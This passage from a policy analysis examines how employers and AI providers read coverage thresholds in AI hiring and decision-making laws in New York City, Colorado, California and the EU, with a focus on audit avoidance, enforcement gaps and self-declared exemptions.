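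The researchers also emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have used no hiring software or may have read the rule narrowly, and 26 replies are too few to represent the whole sample. Under the rule, an employer that also considers other factors still needs an audit if the software's score outweighs each of them. Yet several employers' websites seemed to suggest that the law did not apply because the company did not rely solely on automated tools when hiring. Those employers may have misunderstood the rule or may have wanted to mislead readers.

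Published audits remained rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find as of early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had an audit they could find. As in the Cornell study, the number of employers covered by the law is unknown. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, but Groves and colleagues point out that no survey measures how many employers use it in a way that meets the city's test.

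### What employers told auditors and lawyers

The best evidence about motive comes from employers' paid advisers. *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, 2023), published in the Cybersecurity Law Report, reported that searches of the city's 20 largest employers and of auditors' client lists, and tips from lawyers and auditors, had turned up only five companies' audits. Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, said that several clients had put their audits aside once the final rule clarified that the software's output had to outweigh other factors, explaining that their staff were sufficiently involved in the decisions.

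These companies had apparently thought the law might cover them, and they changed course because of its wording. White attributed the change to the April 2023 rule. The condition about weight had been public since the first draft, but the clients may have waited for it to become final. White lost work as an auditor and has some reason to resent the rule, but the account fits what others heard. James Sherer, a partner at the law firm BakerHostetler, had also met organisations that considered their tools "not sufficiently determinative" to need an audit. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer at Luminos Law, thought many companies were reasonable to take this position, because they used AI to handle more applications without letting it outweigh everything else.

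Whether the position is reasonable depends on how the company uses the software. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the software picks 30 of them for recruiters to read. People choose among the 30, but the software alone has rejected the other 370. K.C. Halm, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, said that an employer in this situation is arguably relying solely on the output, which would bring it back within the law. City guidance from June 2023 supports this view, since it applies the law to screening at any point in the hiring process. Kumarasamy acknowledged that in many cases recruiters will not review all of the lowest-ranked applications. A company therefore has a weak case if it cites its human reviewers but they read only the top-ranked applications.

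Lawyers described two other justifications for not publishing an audit. Some companies discussed no longer using the software for jobs in New York City, which is a lawful way to avoid the duty and doesn't depend on a narrow reading of the law. Kumarasamy did not know whether they had gone ahead. Sherer pointed out that stopping could backfire, because removing a very diverse group of applicants might worsen a company's bias results elsewhere. Sherer also said that some companies may have reasoned that "publish" means only active candidates need to see the results. That reading is much harder to defend, because the statute requires employers to make the summary "publicly available" on their websites.

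Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, and found wide agreement that employers had too much discretion. One participant said the definition "creates huge loopholes". Another said the first hurdle with a client was whether an audit was a good use of resources. Most participants sell audits or related services, so they would gain from a broader law. But some of what they reported was about their own clients' conduct. Wright and colleagues, who discuss the same interviews, report that several audit providers had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

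Those clients knew that the law applied to them, so they were not relying on a narrow reading. Testing the cleaning spray costs money, but the result does not help anyone sue the company. An audit report can, because a low impact ratio is useful evidence for a federal agency or a rejected applicant bringing a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year in city fines, while a discrimination case could cost much more. They suggest that some lawyers may consider it safer to violate the city's law than to publish the audit. The same comparison gives an employer a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law before anyone tests it.

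The published results are consistent with this. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves's team that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below that threshold. One employer withdrew a report in which two groups had ratios below 0.8, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. It may have stopped using the tool in the city. The researchers consider selective publication a plausible explanation for the high ratios but say they cannot prove it with their data. Auditors are also allowed to leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. They did so for a fifth of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous people.

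Other employers seem to have been confused or cautious. In October 2022 the law firm Seyfarth (2022) complained to the department that vague definitions left employers "to guess" which software the law covered, and asked it to name the specific processes. Employers that only wanted a loophole would have less reason to ask for this, although a precise list can also show a company what to avoid. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its tools for New York City jobs to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

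This variety makes it hard to tell when a company is reading the law strategically. If two companies bought the same product and only one published an audit, that would normally look suspicious, but both could be right because the city's test depends on how much weight each employer gives the score. To end this uncertainty, Wright and colleagues and Data & Society recommend covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers would then have much less to interpret, but the law would also cover those that barely look at the scores.

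### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mostly on complaints and, unsurprisingly, received very few, because applicants rarely know whether software produced a score or how much weight a recruiter gave it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review found the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

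The review also examined the department's checks of 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose consulting firm prepares bias audits, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The department had taken the companies' names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had already published audits, so the potential violations were not cases of companies wrongly deciding that the law did not apply to them. The comparison suggests that the department checked published audits poorly, but it does not show how many other employers should have published one.

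In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because outsiders cannot tell which employers the law covers and most test complaints are misrouted, so evidence would be scarce even if many employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the department could do so and rarely did.

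The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use interviews, demonstrations of hiring tools and reviews of system documents in its investigations. These could help it test an employer's claim that a score carries little weight, for example by showing whether recruiters ever open the lowest-ranked applications. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified. An employer that had published nothing and attracted no complaint would therefore still have had little reason to expect an investigation.

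Stricter enforcement has become more likely during 2026. Sam Levine, who previously ran the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau, now heads the department, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, predicts more aggressive investigations and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, though it focuses more on pricing and subscriptions than on hiring. The City Council also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

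DLA Piper, too, advises employers to list their hiring software and work out with lawyers how much weight each tool's output carries. It suggests they consider having outside counsel review their existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential. Such a review might lead some employers to correct an overly narrow reading of the law, but the public would still not learn how they had reached that reading. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which may let the department question employers that have never published an audit.

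## Colorado and California on how much influence counts

New York City's test is whether a score outweighs everything else in a hiring decision. Colorado and California regulate software that affects decisions about loans, housing and health care as well as jobs, and both states' rules take effect on January 1, 2027. Each state sets a threshold for how much the software must contribute to a decision before the company owes anything to the person concerned. Colorado's threshold is low and California's is high, and business groups spent much of 2026 trying to raise Colorado's.

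Colorado's rules apply only to a "consequential decision", which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines as a decision about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven fields: education, employment, homes in Colorado, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. The definition also covers a price or other term that differs from what other people get, if the difference is likely to restrict the person's access. The act excludes "low-stakes or routine" decisions such as scheduling, as well as advertising and fraud prevention.

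California's privacy regulations use the term "significant decision" where Colorado uses "consequential decision". Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's term covers only the provision or denial of a service and leaves out insurance and government benefits. A higher price for the same loan might therefore be a consequential decision in Colorado but not a significant decision in California. Rejecting a job applicant counts in both states, so an employer that wants to avoid the rules has to argue that its software contributed too little to the decision.

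### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

The Colorado General Assembly's first attempt, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), applied to any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. The act defined that phrase more loosely than it sounds. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome. The definition also included any prediction or recommendation about a person that someone used "as a basis" for the decision. A score that recruiters often overrode would probably still have counted, because it could have changed the result.

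Companies lobbied over this text while it was a bill. The Denver Chamber told members in its *2024 Legislative Session Recap* (2024) that it had "secured several amendments", although it still had concerns. Hall & Evans credited itself and other insurance lobbyists with exempting most of their industry in its *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance* (2024). Lobbying records in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* show that the ACLU of Colorado and a teachers' union also wanted amendments. The central definition did not shrink in the bill's later stages. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) contained only the two basic conditions, and legislators later added the words about using an output "as a basis".

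The 2024 act never took effect. Legislators first set a start date of February 1, 2026, then moved it to June 30. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to challenge the act. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the attorney general agreed on April 27 to suspend enforcement, and legal commentators listed the lawsuit, corporate lobbying and working groups led by the governor among the reasons the act was later replaced. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the old provisions and replaced them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* notes that the new act includes several changes the governor's working group had recommended.

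The replacement removed the most expensive duties. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists three: using reasonable care to prevent discrimination, running a risk management programme and assessing each system's impact every year. The new act requires a deployer (a business that uses a covered system) to tell people beforehand that it uses one. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, where that is "commercially reasonable".

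The act also changed the test for coverage. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data and produces output used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone, but only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one that is not too small to matter, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. Holland & Knight's summary refers to a "significant factor" test, apparently meaning the 2024 act's "substantial factor". Neither Colorado act uses "significant factor" in its definitions.

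Mondaq's legal commentary *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes the new trigger as a higher bar. The main difference is that the software must now actually alter an outcome, whereas before it was enough that it could. Under the 2024 act, anyone who understood a company's process could have judged whether the software was covered. Now the answer depends on what happened in a particular decision, which the company knows far more about than anyone else. The company also has to give notice before the decision, when even it cannot be sure whether the software will alter the outcome. It can handle this easily, because the act accepts a prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form.

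The wording is still fairly broad. The act names ranking and scoring as ways of affecting an outcome, so a natural reading covers most software that ranks people for a decision-maker. A company that wants a narrower reading will probably argue that its ranking made no real difference.

### Two meanings for "de minimis"

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights before January 1, 2027, and may also clarify "materially influence". In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law set out two possible standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public which to adopt.

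Under the broader standard, a factor is de minimis only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under the narrower standard, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", which may be the case if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

Suppose a landlord gives a tenant-screening score a weight of 15 percent and bases the rest of the decision on the applicant's income and references. The broader standard covers the score because 15 percent is more than trivial. The landlord can argue that the narrower standard doesn't cover it, because income and references played a significantly larger role.

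The broader standard fits the statute better. "De minimis" ordinarily means trifling, and the act's own list of exceptions uses the words "incidental" and "trivial". Many factors are neither trifling nor substantial, and the narrower standard treats them all as too small to matter. It also reuses the phrase "substantial factor" from the repealed act with almost the opposite effect. In 2024 the phrase covered nearly anything that could change a result, but here it excludes factors that others clearly outweigh. Still, the legislature specifically authorized the department to clarify the term through presumptions, examples and "objective indicators", which should help the department defend its choice against a challenge.

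The department said that, in writing both options, it had drawn on the act's wording, the interpretation of "de minimis" in Colorado law and the comments it had received. Among the commenters, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for a tighter threshold, complaining that the statute's was significantly lower than California's. NetChoice, which represents online businesses, wanted the rules to require "substantial, actual reliance" on the software. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2026), an advocacy group, reported in July that it had asked the department to close loopholes in the act.

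The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, includes an example of what an employer should tell a rejected candidate when a software score and the interviewers' scores counted equally. In New York City, by contrast, that employer could argue that it needs no audit because the software's score did not outweigh the others.

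### How a presumption shifts the burden of proof

Whoever brings a case normally has to prove it, so to enforce the Colorado act, the attorney general would have to show that the software's output was more than a de minimis factor and that it affected the outcome. Much of the evidence would be a recruiter's own recollection, and a recruiter's claim to have reached the same view independently is hard to disprove.

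Both proposed standards deal with this through a rebuttable presumption, which treats something as true until the company proves otherwise. The attorney general would have to establish three simpler facts:

- the software ranked, scored or classified the person, made some other inference about them, or limited the available options;
- the decision-maker saw the output, or someone used it to screen what the decision-maker saw;
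- the decision was consistent with the output.

Company records and the rejection itself could often establish all three. The law would then presume that the output materially influenced the decision, and the company would have to offer evidence that it didn't. With this presumption, missing records would hurt the company's case instead of the state's.

The 2024 act also contained a rebuttable presumption, but it favoured companies. If a company had met the act's other requirements, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care.

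How much the new presumption helps the state depends on what a company must do to overcome it. Some presumptions stand unless the company persuades the judge otherwise. Others require only enough evidence to reopen the question, and the state must then prove its case in the usual way. The August proposal provides that evidence "may" rebut the presumption but does not specify which kind of presumption this is. If a manager's statement is enough to reopen the question, the presumption helps the state much less.

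In the cleaning-spray example, if a presumption raised the company's chance of losing in court from 60 to 90 percent, the expected penalty would rise from $750,000 to $1.125 million, and testing for $1 million would become the cheaper choice. But a presumption matters only once a case begins, so it does not make the regulator more likely to notice a violation. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act, because it gives individuals no right to sue. A company that decides its software isn't covered will post no notice, so rejected applicants may never learn that they had grounds to complain.

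The presumption gives companies a reason to keep records. The act requires deployers to retain the records they need to show compliance, but it defines a deployer as a business that uses covered software. A company that has decided its software isn't covered can therefore conclude that this duty doesn't apply to it. Yet those records may be its only defence if the attorney general investigates. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw advises that either standard could require organisations to preserve evidence that a person exercised independent judgment.

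The two standards differ in what that evidence has to show. Under the broader one, a company could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before receiving the software's output, or never consulted it. It could also point to a documented, consistently applied rule, such as a minimum grade average. Under the narrower one, the company would show that the decision-maker reviewed substantial other information, understood it and had the authority to decide, and that the outcome was consistent with that information. A manager could therefore see a low score before reading the person's file, and this kind of evidence wouldn't reveal whether the score affected that reading.

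### The October draft and its critics

On October 6 the department issued an interim draft that adopted the narrower standard and kept the presumption. Business groups had pushed for this. In its September *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that the broader standard could cover almost any output that a decision-maker saw and happened to agree with. The department had already written both options by then, so the Chamber may have influenced the choice but did not come up with the narrower standard.

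The Chamber still objected to the presumption. On its behalf, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that agreement between a person and a machine does not show that the machine caused the decision. A trained reviewer who reaches the right answer independently will often agree with an accurate tool, so the presumption "penalizes accuracy". It also seems to remove a reason to have human reviewers.

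This is a fair criticism of agreement as proof of influence, since an accurate tool and a careful recruiter will often agree. The presumption will therefore apply to many innocent decisions, but the company can rebut it with records that a careful recruiter could easily make. The Chamber would instead drop the test of agreement and judge influence by the factors that would otherwise rebut the presumption, such as whether the reviewer had authority and examined other information. The attorney general would then probably have to prove that a review was not independent, which is the fact outsiders are least able to discover.

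The Chamber also asked the department to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an eligibility threshold. At the hearing on October 26, technology and banking groups pressed the attorney general to reconsider the rules and the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

EPIC and two other consumer advocacy groups called the rules a positive step, but EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". The narrower standard gives some reason for concern. Most hiring managers have the authority to hire and understand the job, so those two conditions exclude few of them. Whether a company can rebut the presumption then depends mainly on whether someone reviewed "substantial" other information, and the company will be the first to decide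 what counts as substantial.

### California's higher threshold

California's regulations cover software only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that this happens when a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand what the output means and how to use it, weigh it with other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently.

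This is close to the evidence that would rebut the presumption under Colorado's narrower standard. If the final rules keep that standard, companies will have obtained much of the California test in Colorado, even though Colorado's statute sets a lower threshold. But a company whose software ranks people would still start out covered in Colorado and have to show why it shouldn't be. In California, human involvement is part of the definition, so a company that thinks its staff meet the test can conclude that it has no regulated technology.

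California's rules also reach fewer businesses. They apply only to companies that have more than roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado sets no minimum size and includes nonprofits. But California generally requires more of the companies it covers, which must let people opt out of the software or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Some hiring tools are exempt from that requirement if they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. These heavier duties give companies more reason to claim that their staff are involved.

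### One job, 200 applicants

Suppose 200 people apply for one job. Software ranks the applications, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and hires one of those applicants. Of the 199 people rejected, 180 had applications that nobody read, while the recruiter considered the other 19.

The ranking determined the outcome for the 180 rejected applicants. Even Colorado's narrower standard would apply, because the employer used the ranks to choose which files the recruiter saw, each rejection matched a low rank, and the recruiter reviewed nothing else about these people. California's rules would also apply, since nobody analysed their files. Colorado defines a consequential decision as one about a particular consumer, and California's definition includes a denial, so the employer would have a weak argument if it claimed that it made only one decision, choosing whom to hire, and that a person made it.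 The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument about credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling.

For the other 19, the answer depends on the wording. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, concludes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the presumption would apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. But "consistent with the outcome" is vague for a ranking, which orders people without recommending whom to hire. If the recruiter hires the applicant ranked ninth, rejecting the applicant ranked first seems inconsistent with the ranking, while rejecting the one ranked fifteenth seems consistent with it, even if the recruiter never thought about the rank.

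The table assumes that the employer is large enough for California's rules and that the recruiter saw the ranks before reading the files.

| Wording | Does it reach the 180 whose files nobody read? | Does it reach the 19 rejected after a person read their files? | What could take the employer outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's rule | Arguably, because the rank alone rejected them | Not if another factor counted at least as much as the rank | Read every file and give the rank no more weight than another factor |
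| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Yes | Yes | Stop ranking applicants with AI |
| Colorado, broader standard | Yes | Presumably, where the rank and the result agree | Record a judgment on every file before anyone sees the ranks |
| Colorado, narrower standard | Yes | Probably not | Read every file properly, even with the ranks in view |
| California's regulations | Yes | No, if the recruiter understands the ranking and can depart from it | Read every file properly, even with the ranks in view |

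To fall outside the narrower wordings honestly, an employer has to spend time on review. If a recruiter spends three minutes on each file, reading 20 takes an hour and reading 200 takes ten. The software was supposed to save those nine extra hours. Because none of the tests sets a minimum time, an employer could have the recruiter open all 200 files for a few seconds each and call that a review. A presumption would at least require the employer to support that description. The recruiter's log might show that nobody spent more than five seconds on the lowest-ranked files, which would be poor evidence of an independent review.

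The employer could also hide the ranks by having the software pass on the top 20 files without numbers, so that the recruiter never sees an output. Under Colorado's broader standard, evidence that the decision-maker did not view the output can help rebut the presumption. That rebuttal should fail here, because the presumption expressly covers output used to screen what the decision-maker sees, and the software had already used the ranks to screen out 180 people.

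Alternatively, the employer could change what the software produces. Colorado excludes tools that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. Software that condensed each application into a paragraph might qualify for the exclusion, but probably not if the paragraph described the applicant as a poor fit, because that is an inference about the person. The employer could also replace the ranking with a fixed requirement, such as three years' experience. Both proposed standards leave some room for this, and the Chamber wants an outright exemption for it.

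The act also excludes some chatbots that give consumers information, if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policy prohibits such decisions. A vendor can meet the last condition by writing the policy. An employer that deliberately used such a chatbot to rank applicants would find it harder to rely on the exclusion, because it would intend the chatbot for a consequential decision.

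The employer could stop using the software. In its comments on the rules, AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, described employment as a narrow area in which the burden is "easily remedied" by not using ADMT for hiring in Colorado. The employer could also read every file properly, which would give all 200 applicants the human attention that the law is meant to encourage. Neither option requires a narrow interpretation of the law. An interpretation becomes strategic when the company keeps the same process and changes only how it describes that process.

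### What the record shows before 2027

Nobody has yet had to comply with either state's rules, so the evidence so far comes from lobbying over the text. It shows what companies wanted the words to mean and some of what they obtained, but not how they will apply those words in private. The lobbying record may become useful later, because when CCIA complained that Colorado's "non-de minimis" threshold was significantly lower than California's, it accepted that Colorado's statute covers companies that California's rules do not. A CCIA member that later claimed the two thresholds had always meant the same thing would contradict its own trade association, though the claim would be easier to defend if Colorado's final rules adopted the narrower standard.

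Companies will choose their first readings when the risk of a penalty is low. According to Crenshaw, the department promised in a letter accompanying the October draft to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber objects that this promise does not bind the attorney general, and wants at least 12 months between the publication of the final rules and the start of any duties under them. The act also gives companies a right to cure, meaning a chance to correct a violation. In the economic model, a company with a plausible argument for a narrow reading would therefore have little to lose by adopting it in early 2027. Readings adopted then may last, because managers build them into software settings and hiring checklists.

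In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI's lawsuit was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. The attorney general agreed to the suspension when only the 2024 act existed, so it is also unclear how far the suspension limits enforcement of the replacement act.

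## The European Union's exemption that AI providers grant themselves

In New York City and Colorado, each business that uses software has to work out whether the law covers it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 leaves that question mostly to the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. If a provider correctly exempts a hiring tool from the act's rules on high-risk systems, the employers that buy the tool have no obligations under those rules either.

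A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already has to pass an outside safety assessment. Or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, among other things.

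The exemption applies only to systems listed in Annex III. Under Article 6 of the act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The wording is close to Colorado's "materially influences", but the EU exemption is open only to a system that meets one of four conditions. The provider decides whether its system does, which the law firm Freshfields describes as letting providers "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk. Lawmakers openly chose this self-scoping, although an authority can later overrule the provider.

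### The four conditions

The act gave the European Commission until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines on classification. The Commission missed that date, published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and took comments until July 23. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The table is based on the draft's explanations and examples.

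| Condition | What could qualify | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking the applications |
| It improves the result of a finished human activity | Flagging contradictions in an official's completed report | Proposing a substantially different conclusion |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's past grading | Replacing the teacher's grades without proper human review |
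| It prepares for an assessment | Giving a benefits official references to the relevant law | Recommending how to decide the claim |

A provider needs to meet only one condition. Under the draft, it does not also have to show that its system is harmless, and some risk may remain. But the Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and to remember that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome. Providers will rely on the one-condition rule when authorities cite these limits to challenge an exemption.

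The conditions mostly separate handling information about a case from judging the case. Software that scans visa files, converts them to text and puts each document in a fixed folder could be exempt. If it also labels some documents "less useful", it probably performs more than a narrow procedural task, since an official may never open those documents. Search tools are harder to classify. The act's preamble gives searching as an example of a preparatory task, but search tools usually rank results by relevance, and the draft treats ranking as a sign that software does more than a procedural task.

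A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, even if it meets one of the conditions. The act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, finances or reliability. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgment or prediction. In one of the draft's examples, a company uses software to check whether its recruiters depart from past hiring patterns. This could meet the third condition, but the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles them, though not the applicants, and cannot be exempt.

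Under the profiling rule, software that ranks the 200 applicants for one job in the earlier case is high-risk however carefully the recruiter reads the files, because it evaluates how well each applicant would do the job. In California, an employer could avoid the rules by having a competent person review every application, but under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring a human to be involved. Human involvement matters only as evidence of what the software does, for example whether a person had really finished an assessment before the software checked it.

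### Where a provider still has room to choose

A provider may not need the exemption if it can argue that its system isn't on the act's list of high-risk uses. Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, which the act defines by the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor could therefore describe a program that ranks job applications as a general tool for analysing documents.

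Under the general chapter of the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes it. But if a provider clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, its system may well stay off the high-risk list even if a few customers use it to rank applicants. Those customers could then become responsible for the provider's duties because they changed the system's purpose.

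A provider could also divide one job among several programs, each of which looks harmless. Under the draft, the programs count as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. This rule works well when one vendor sells all the programs, but its effect is less clear when a vendor sells only a program that extracts each applicant's years of experience into a table, and a recruiter sorts the table and reads only the top 20 of 200 applications. The vendor can argue that a person chose the criterion and that its program only turns text into structured data, which the act's preamble gives as an example of a narrow procedural task. An authority could answer that the table shaped the decision on the 180 people whose applications nobody read, including anyone whose experience the program misread.

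Providers seem to have expected more freedom than the draft guidelines give them. The exemption "could be narrower than many providers anticipate", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). This is a lawyer's impression, not a survey of providers, and law firms gain when clients worry about compliance. But it is what we would expect if companies had planned around a generous reading of the exemption.

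### How the exemption entered the act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such exemption and treated every listed system as high-risk. The member states' governments, acting through the Council, wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The European Parliament's June 2023 version exempted listed systems that posed no significant risk, but providers relying on this exemption first had to notify a national authority, which had three months to object.

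The negotiators kept an exemption but dropped the requirement to notify an authority and wait. In September 2023, during the negotiations, more than a hundred civil society groups asked them to return to the Commission's original approach. The groups argued that companies with an interest in avoiding the rules should not decide whether the rules applied to them. According to press reports, the Parliament's legal service warned that autumn that the draft exemption would create legal uncertainty. The final act keeps the exemption but excludes profiling from it and requires providers who use it to register their systems.

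In a study from the same year, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to apply the draft act to 106 AI systems. It classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as not high-risk, and could not classify the other 40 percent. The study predates the four conditions, and an organisation that works with companies has some interest in showing that a law is unclear. Still, the results suggest that classification would have been difficult even for companies acting in good faith, so a provider that misclassifies a system has not necessarily done so on purpose.

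Researchers cannot yet repeat the exercise with providers' real decisions, because the exemption does not apply until December 2027.

### What authorities and the public can check

A provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment before it sells the system. Under the draft, the document should describe the system's purpose, explain why it falls on the Annex III list, name the condition that the provider relies on and why it is met, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. National authorities can ask to see it. In New York City, by contrast, an employer can decide, without writing anything down, that the law does not cover its software. But a written assessment can also protect a company by making a misreading of the law look like an honest mistake.

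The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database, as providers of high-risk systems on the list generally must. Most of the database will be open to the public, but entries for policing and migration systems go into a non-public section. Registration could reduce the problem of null compliance that Wright and colleagues found in New York City. In principle, a hiring tool sold in the EU should appear in the database as either high-risk or exempt. If it is missing, its provider may have broken the law, or may have concluded that hiring was never the tool's intended purpose. Outsiders would at least know how many providers had claimed the exemption, a figure with no equivalent in New York City.

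The database is of limited use to individuals because it lists products, not the businesses that use them. A rejected job applicant would have to know which software the employer bought. Exempt systems carry none of the high-risk duties, so those rules would not require the employer to tell them.

The Commission tried to remove this registration duty in 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus on AI package. The Parliament and the Council put it back, according to a law firm's alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The law also shortened the registration form, so providers no longer have to summarize their grounds for claiming the exemption or list the countries where the system is on sale.

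Without the summary, the public will still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not why. If fifty hiring tools all appear under "preparatory task", nobody outside the authorities will be able to tell which ones have poor reasons. The change saves providers very little work because, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out, they still have to write the full assessment. Authorities can ask for any of these assessments, but they will have less information to help them choose which to ask for.

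If an authority disagrees with a provider, it can evaluate the system, reclassify it and order the provider to comply. For a large company, fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is far more than New York City's $1,500 a day. But the fine for misclassification applies when the provider meant to circumvent the rules, and that is hard to prove. In the cleaning-spray example, suppose the regulator could prove this motive in only a third of the cases it would otherwise win. The expected fine would fall from $750,000 to $250,000, while the tests would still cost $1 million. The company would also have to pay for the tests if it lost, but only if someone had caught it. A provider with a plausible argument therefore risks little by claiming the exemption first and complying if an authority objects.

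The Commission can also change the conditions, and it must delete one if solid evidence shows that keeping it would leave people less protected than the act intends. Much of that evidence would have to come from the exempted systems, so the shorter registration form may make a bad condition harder to spot.

### The delay, and systems already on sale

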